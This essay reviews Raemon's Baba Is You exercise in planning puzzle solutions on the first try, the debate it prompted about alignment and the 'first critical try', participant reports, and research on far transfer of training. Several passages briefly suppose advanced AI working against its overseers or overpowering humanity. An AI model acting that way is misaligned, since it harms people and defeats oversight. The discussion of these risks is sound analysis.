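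A third commenter compared alignment with cryptography, where the usual advice is not to build your own system. *Doing Crypto* (2014) calls this the oldest advice on the subject and notes that even professionals often get cryptographic protocols wrong. People who find it hard to judge a new cipher expect it to be unsafe, rather than giving it even odds, because one successful attack is enough to break it. Uncertainty about each part of a system also makes the whole less likely to be safe. If a system has ten parts, each with an independent 30% chance of containing a flaw, the probability that it has no flaws is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

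In *Schneier's Law*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes people who create a cipher they cannot break themselves and treat this as evidence that nobody can. The Baba Is You players made a very similar mistake when they could not find another solution and treated this as evidence that there was none.

The comparison works only if an alignment plan resembles a security system, with something intelligent searching for its weaknesses. Another commenter accepted this and argued that a deliberately deceptive puzzle is therefore a good model of the problem. They expected first plans to succeed much more often in a game about building bridges, where nothing is trying to defeat the builder. People who expect advanced AI to make ordinary mistakes, rather than work against its overseers, will find the bridge a better comparison. Someone else asked whether the original objection should also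 make people distrust arguments that AI will turn out well by default. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed, and said that all such arguments can support different conclusions depending on a person's background beliefs.

The objection still has some merit even if the cryptography comparison holds. The participants were wrong about X, but they were also wrong that the level was impossible without X. Someone who fails to find a workable alignment plan and concludes that none exists may be making that second mistake. The sessions do not support this confident pessimism, though they do not address other arguments for danger. Raemon acknowledged some confirmation bias. He first thought the results looked like what Yudkowsky had been complaining about, and he realized only later that they should also worry anyone who hopes to bypass current machine learning and solve the hard problem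 on the first try. He put his own probability of doom between 10% and 90%.

*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* applies cryptography's "don't roll your own" rule to theories about the nature of morality. It explains that the rule allows new ideas, such as new ciphers, but forbids relying on them for anything important before extensive review and a consensus that they are sound. For alignment plans, this would mean having many other people look for the step that fails, which the solitary version of Raemon's exercise does not include.

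### "One critical try"

The exercise resembles alignment most closely if alignment also has to work the first time. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that it does. People have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure then would kill everyone. He thinks people could solve alignment with unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard scientific problems.

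In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument as a gap between "before" and "after" an AI becomes strong enough to overpower humanity. Engineers can study and fix an AI's failures before that point, but afterward, methods they could test only on weaker systems have to work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test freely on the ground but usually cannot repair after launch.

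In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but rejected the further idea that researchers can learn nothing useful about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism of the 2025 book, arguing that its case relies heavily on a sudden leap in AI ability. If progress is more gradual, developers have more chances to learn from each generation of systems and use those lessons to make the next one safe. In the exchange around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill favors a "kitchen sink" approach and puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%.

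On Christiano's view, Raemon's rules are too strict to represent alignment, because they ban all experiments until the plan is ready. A closer match would let players experiment freely on easier levels, then require them to solve a harder level containing something new on the first try. The newcomers did roughly this, but they had played only a couple of opening levels before the one they failed. The main dispute is over how well experience with weaker AI systems will prepare researchers for stronger ones, and a puzzle game cannot settle it.

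Commenters under Raemon's post made a similar argument. One quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who holds that a new field always has unknown unknowns, so a strategy that can't survive its first surprise will fail. The same commenter quoted the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks that reasoning correctly without any experiments is nearly impossible and that the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly. Both remarks fit what happened to Bob, and Pope's also suggests experimenting early so that the surprises come sooner.

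Another commenter went further, arguing that if a problem demands a complete plan that works the first time, that is a sign the problem is impossible and people should do something else. A reader replied that there may be no easier option. When asked about surgery and bomb disposal, the commenter said that these allow few attempts, but that a single mistake can usually be recovered from.

### Vaintrob's criticism and Raemon's answer

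In January 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob's *Alignment is not all you need* made the best-developed case for a different response. Vaintrob liked the original exercise but was annoyed by the lesson people took from it. He thinks people who discover that they are bad at solving complex problems in one shot should avoid having to do so. He would give up on scenarios in which researchers gain no new insight before the decisive step. He considers success in those scenarios basically impossible without superhuman help, and he thinks attempts tend to do harm because people who believe they have found the perfect solution will sacrifice everything else to it.

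Vaintrob was responding to an article by Adam Jones, who had spent weeks looking for plans that covered the whole problem of AI safety and found none that were very clear. Vaintrob thought it was too early to look for such plans. He argued that researchers know little about what advanced AI will look like or which worries will later seem silly, and that a detailed plan would commit them to their current concepts. He would rather they fill gaps in their understanding first. He still did not want them to work at random, and accepted that some safety research is too abstract to be useful in any realistic future.

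Raemon replied that he had already changed his mind on some of this by the time he wrote *Optimistic Assumptions*, and that he had meant its warnings to theorists as seriously as its warnings to experimenters. He agreed that real plans will change along the way, but he thought researchers should still have a clear story of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem, and that most don't. He plans the next round of work concretely, sketches the rest assuming nothing major changes, and includes looking for better feedback and changing direction as part of the plan. He expects people without such a picture to waste effort in predictable ways. In the comments on his own post, he had said that both concerns, the single critical try and the need for experiments, might be "hair on fire" important.

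Vaintrob answered that they largely agreed, and that he objected less to Raemon's post than to responses that told alignment researchers to try harder at one-shot puzzles. He remembered how seriously young players in school chess clubs took the rule against touching pieces while thinking. But strong players in friendly games constantly move the pieces to show each other positions several moves ahead. They could follow the same moves in their heads, but they stand out because they have better ideas about which positions to look at. Vaintrob thinks that science advances mostly through this kind of judgment, and that people develop it by repeatedly testing their intuitions.

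## What other participants reported, and whether the skill carries over

Several people who did the exercise without Raemon described it in comments under his post. They generally did better than the three junior researchers whose nine forecasts all failed. However, all of the commenters had played the game before, and people who do well at an exercise are probably more likely to write about it.

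### A meetup and some individual players

In the spring of 2025, a rationality meetup group in Waterloo, Ontario, spent an evening on the exercise. The players planned with pen and paper instead of Raemon's online worksheet. They did two rounds, with half an hour of ordinary play in between to build intuition, because most of them were new to the game or hadn't played it for years. Some worked alone and others in pairs.

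kaleb, a mathematics PhD student who took Raemon's role for the evening, had played a little about five years earlier. The student found "Tiny Pond" too easy, remembered how everything in it worked, and was so sure of each step that there was almost nothing to estimate. Writing out a whole solution before moving still seemed worthwhile, and kaleb planned to do it again on other levels.

A participant who runs a policy nonprofit, and who had once played about the first third of the game, found the same level very difficult. Working alone, they were still stuck after two rounds of strategies and metastrategies. After the half hour of ordinary play, they did "The River" with a partner, and the pair found the correct solution after one round of planning. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from learning, since the level was different and the player had help.

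When Raemon asked the policy worker whether they had learned anything useful, they said the exercise had felt productive. In their job, they spend a lot of time reacting to current events and do little rigorous work on hard problems. They already had a vague, intuitive way of planning strategy, and the exercise turned it into definite steps, such as setting a timer, generating several plans and giving each a probability.

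Another player solved both levels with the first plan they carried out. In each case they had already discarded many promising plans, either because success seemed too unlikely or important parts were missing. They normally explore a puzzle until they find the interaction it depends on, and they were surprised to have several "aha!" moments without making a move. They thought the probabilities had helped. When they gave a plan only about a 10% chance because some mechanic probably didn't work the way it needed to, they looked for a different plan. The junior researchers had been in a similar position, but they raised the probability and went ahead.

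The most detailed record comes from someone who practiced alone, in February 2025 or later. They had finished only the game's first world and wanted to solve each level on the first try with about 90% confidence. They recorded their screen and voice, labeled their notes "assumption", "plan A" or "insight", and timed each stretch of thinking. They entered their forecasts in Fatebook, a website for tracking predictions.

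The first level took 45 minutes and the second 40, each followed by 20 minutes of reflection. On both, the player's first idea would have failed, but they could tell they needed to keep thinking and then found a correct solution. The third level was easy. The player found five possible solutions and gave each a 65% to 90% chance of working, and all five worked. This doesn't show that the forecasts were too low, because a well-calibrated player would see all five succeed between 12% and 59% of the time if the solutions were independent, and plans for the same level tend to succeed or fail together.

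### The complaint that nobody does research this way

Many people at the Waterloo meetup thought the exercise was artificial, because a researcher would always play around with a problem before planning a solution. kaleb replied that playing around would take too many resources for some problems, and would emphasize this more if running the session again. A browser version of the game already helps make this point by keeping track of imaginary development time.

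The student also suggested letting players plan two or three small experiments, run them, and then return to the long-term plan, as researchers often do, but wondered whether this would defeat the purpose of anticipating surprises. It probably wouldn't, because players can forecast the result of an experiment just as they forecast a step in a plan, and choosing only two or three makes them decide which of their uncertainties matter most. Raemon's later worksheet penalizes players for every move, which discourages experiments but doesn't require players to choose them in advance.

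Raemon answered that he had introduced Baba Is You mainly as a counterbalance for people from fields that lean towards experiment. He thinks it is generally valuable to practice forms of thinking that don't come naturally, to avoid getting into a rut. This purpose is more modest than the one Vaintrob criticized, since people can practice planning without experiments and still prefer to experiment when they can. It also means the game suits some people better than others. kaleb suspected that it was too similar to years of mathematical training, and wanted to try the same kind of planning on something completely foreign, such as making a wooden chair.

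Other readers proposed challenges that are closer to research in different ways. One recommended finishing Outer Wilds or Subnautica, a game of underwater survival, without failing once. The player can explore and learn but has to avoid disaster. The reader had failed at both, and blamed the death in Subnautica on not expecting one mechanic, measuring another carelessly, and building too little redundancy into the backup plans.

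Another reader suggested designing a Baba Is You level instead of solving one. The level has to force the player to undo at least two moves while a bug is about to send the game into an infinite loop. The reader found a working design after four days, at a few hours a day. They compared the experience to research in a field that has no settled framework yet, because they built their understanding gradually and kept running into apparent paradoxes that made the task look impossible.

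### The workshops

Raemon also used the game in longer workshops, where its effects are harder to separate from those of everything else he taught. Nine people came to the four-day workshop in April 2024, and two of them dropped out. The *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* lists eight answers to a question about how worthwhile the workshop was compared with what people would otherwise have been able to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about the same, the average was 5.5. The lowest score was 4, which two people gave.

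Those ratings cover the whole workshop, and the Baba Is You puzzle took up only part of the first day. Participants spent most of the remaining time on their own plans and work. The one poor rating of the exercise itself came from the participant who had returned to an abandoned level. That rating may have been more about the level than the method.

Raemon hoped people would leave the workshop with better plans, but wrote that he hadn't obviously succeeded. Nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people said they basically no longer had a concrete plan, after spending much of the workshop on how they should be planning, and one realized they badly needed a vacation. Raemon was unsure whether one workshop could realistically do more. When he applied the same techniques to himself, he needed about three weeks to change his plans significantly.

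Raemon originally wanted to train the junior researchers in MATS, but a colleague objected that deep habits of thought are very hard to teach and that people mostly seem either to have them or not. At best, the colleague expected a three-month program that would take one or two years to develop. Raemon disagreed, but he switched to a group of related skills that he could teach quickly.

A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, attended a shorter workshop on 4–6 October 2024 and wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*. The author worked on three Baba Is You levels over two sessions and realized only afterwards that the same blind spot had caused trouble in all three. Once sure enough of how the world works, the author stops considering alternatives too soon. On one level, a solution seemed to be the only possible one until it failed, and the author then found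 the right one immediately. The author suggests pretending that a favorite solution is impossible, even while believing in it, and asking what the next guess would be.

This remedy would have suited the three junior researchers, who had also stopped looking for alternatives too early. People lose nothing by trying it before the first move. The author wasn't sure people could pretend convincingly enough for it to work.

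The workshop also left the author with more respect for quick experiments, which people "take for granted until they're missing". Participants commonly concluded that nobody can think anything through in advance, or that experiments are enormously powerful. The author agreed with the second conclusion only for quick experiments. Planning ahead is still worthwhile when each test takes weeks or months of engineering, though the author admitted it was hard to stay in that frame of mind while looking at a puzzle game.

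### Working backwards from the goal

Raemon's own main lesson from Baba Is You was to backchain, which means starting from the goal and working out what must come just before it. Forward chaining starts from what the player can do now. In the invented level with the flag across the water, a forward-chaining player might start by pushing the rock because it is within reach. A backchaining player would start by imagining Baba on the flag, see that Baba must first cross the water, and then look for ways to make the water harmless, which might not involve the rock.

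In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon says the game frightened him because it showed how easily he could lose time to a level's dead ends. He wasted less effort when he asked what the final stages of a solution would have to look like. For complicated real plans, he recommends having at least one concrete story of success and one complete path to it from the resources available now. He also suggests making a tally mark whenever the work seems to have drifted, and asking whether it still serves the goal.

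He accepts that forward chaining can be fine elsewhere. Someone starting a company can often follow whatever looks promising, because many outcomes would count as success. He thinks preventing an AI catastrophe is different because only a fairly narrow set of outcomes would be acceptable, which is part of the case for backchaining.

A commenter on Raemon's July 2024 post objected that the junior researchers had tried to backchain and done badly. The commenter thought they would have made the most progress by playing around with many possibilities, which is closer to forward chaining, and that if the rules allowed only one attempt, the most important improvement would be to get more attempts. Raemon replied that the participants had mostly been forward chaining in their heads, imagining moves from the starting position, and had come up with their questionable assumptions only after getting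 stuck. He acknowledged that the post hadn't made this clear.

His reply is plausible, but the last part of their reasoning looks like backchaining. They asked what a solution would require, then mistakenly treated the answer as probably true.

Backchaining can also start from the wrong ending. The player who solved both levels on the first attempt often had the beginning and end of a plan and spent a long time trying to connect them when no connection existed. The player did better by dropping the whole plan and looking for a different approach.

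Raemon wrote to Vaintrob in 2025 that his plans should both work backwards from the key problems and move forward through achievable goals with at least tolerable feedback. He has also found that studying the board without touching anything helps in ordinary play, because he now more easily notices when he is moving things around pointlessly.

### Whether practice carries over

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks very similar to the ones practiced, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that have little in common with them. Someone who gets better at new Baba Is You levels shows near transfer. Raemon hopes the exercise will lead to better plans for research and other work, which would be much farther transfer.

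A reader argued to the Timaeus author that deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real situation, while the workshop mostly used simple, constrained problems with clear feedback. The reader would find it convincing if the techniques had helped someone make progress on a big problem they had been stuck on for a while.

The author thought it was too early to tell and that the effect would be hard to measure, but guessed that a few weeks of trying hard to apply the techniques had already saved them days of work, counting time they expected to save over the following months. They could imagine that fully absorbing the lessons at the start of the year would have saved weeks at a time, perhaps adding up to months. The author removed four concrete examples from the original version before publishing. These estimates cover a whole set of techniques, and the author singled out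 metastrategic brainstorming rather than one-shot planning.

Raemon answered the same reader from his own experience, saying that he basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems any more. He gave this little weight, because people can easily be deluded about whether their approach is good. He also said that six months earlier he had given only a 10% chance that, in a particular week, he would suggest to a colleague at Lightcone, where he works, that they make several plans and choose the best. He did so several times that week. This is fair evidence that he had kept the habit, but it doesn't show that his colleagues' plans got better.

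He had good reason to be careful about feelings of progress. His work on his first *Thinking Physics* problem had also felt productive and reasonable, but he got the wrong answer, while a study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right.

His experience with calibration is more discouraging. He became good at a calibration game from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy within a couple of hours, but the improvement did not carry over very well to forecasts about things he cared about. Calibration is a fairly simple skill, and the game and his real forecasts both involved putting probabilities on statements. Since the skill transferred poorly even between such similar tasks, separate evidence is needed that practice at planning puzzle solutions helps with planning a research program, which is a much larger step.

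A commenter on the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* described how games could teach the wrong thing. The discussion was about Luck Be a Landlord, a strategy game that participants played while estimating the value of their choices. The commenter said that people playing a game for the first time can often do well by "reading the designer's mind". For example, designers tend to make healing abilities stronger than players expect, so an experienced gamer can guess that healing is a good choice without understanding the game. The commenter thought that playing only once makes this problem worse, because players have to guess what they would otherwise learn from experience.

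Raemon agreed that many of the skills were specific to games. He wanted people to practice more general habits, such as making predictions at all and thinking about which things matter strategically, and then apply them to real decisions the next day. The skills are less game-specific in Baba Is You than in Luck Be a Landlord because players can see the whole level. But players can still guess that a tile is there for a reason or that an obvious solution is a trap, and researchers don't have such hints when they work on real problems.

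Raemon still considers a proper scientific test the right thing to aim for. People often ask why he hasn't run a randomized controlled trial, while others tell him that a real one would be too expensive. In early 2025 he said he was focusing instead on whether the training helps people in their jobs, because he thinks most of them want to know this. A trial would show what works on average for some group, but not whether the training is worthwhile for a particular person. He was therefore helping past participants build the skills into their daily lives, with five-minute versions and a short list of questions to ask every morning.

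Tracking the effects on daily work tests the outcome that matters, but it has no comparison group. A person whose work improves after a workshop can't know how it would have gone otherwise. They may have signed up during an unusually bad period, or gained experience in the meantime. An average result from a trial would be a useful starting point for such a person.

Research on game and brain training gives little reason to expect far transfer. In *Cognitive training* (2023), Gobet and Sala reviewed recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, and concluded that the overall far-transfer effect of cognitive training is zero. They also found little or no real difference between types of training, so choosing a better kind of exercise would not obviously help. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about whether general cognitive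 training improves performance in sports.

The results for video games are more favorable. Smith and Basak (2023), in *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training*, combined 63 studies with 2,079 participants and found an average gain in cognition of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. They found some transfer to higher-order cognition, and a game's specific features predicted the results better than its genre did. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) describes the meta-analyses of game training as mixed.

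Even when people do better on cognitive tests, the improvement may not carry over to everyday life. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (2026) reviews nine studies of games made for training. Players consistently improved at the functions they had practiced, but improvement on tasks unlike the training varied and was often absent. Some interventions improved mathematics or classroom behavior, while other gains seemed to come from motivation rather than any change in thinking.

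*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) covers people with mild cognitive impairment. In five trials with 397 participants, the far-transfer effect at least 12 weeks after training was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.29). Three trials that measured everyday functioning soon after training also found no clear benefit, but they were too small to rule one out.

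These studies mostly concern basic abilities such as attention and memory, which people try to strengthen through repeated practice. Raemon teaches explicit procedures as well. Someone who has learned to ask "What else might happen?" can decide to ask it about a research plan without becoming any better at thinking in general. He has guessed that about five simple prompts could give most people 50–85% of the value of metastrategic brainstorming on moderately hard problems, though he said he had no data to support this. If he is right, the main difficulty will be remembering to use the prompts without a worksheet. He expects harder problems to require the full skill of inventing new strategies, and the discouraging results on far transfer are more relevant to that skill.

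### Use since 2024

The exercise is now easier to run than when Raemon first published it. The organizer of the Waterloo meetup called it very easy to run because someone else had already designed everything. The organizer also noted that players can share laptops, since they spend most of the time looking at the starting position. A free browser version with different colors includes the recommended levels, so a group no longer needs to buy the game. Raemon's current worksheet links to this version and has separate instructions for people working alone and people in a class.

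He advertised more four-day workshops in the fall of 2024. He has also considered a program in which people would live on site for three or four weeks and work on ambitious, confusing projects, with occasional lessons. He said this was closest to what he originally wanted and the version he most expected to work.

His public work on the training seems to have slowed since then. A reader who nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for LessWrong's annual review praised him for keeping alive the site's original aim of improving human rationality, but added that he didn't seem to have continued the work. The Waterloo meetup in 2025 is the latest group session with a clear public record. People may well have used the exercise privately in 2026, since it takes only a browser and a free afternoon.
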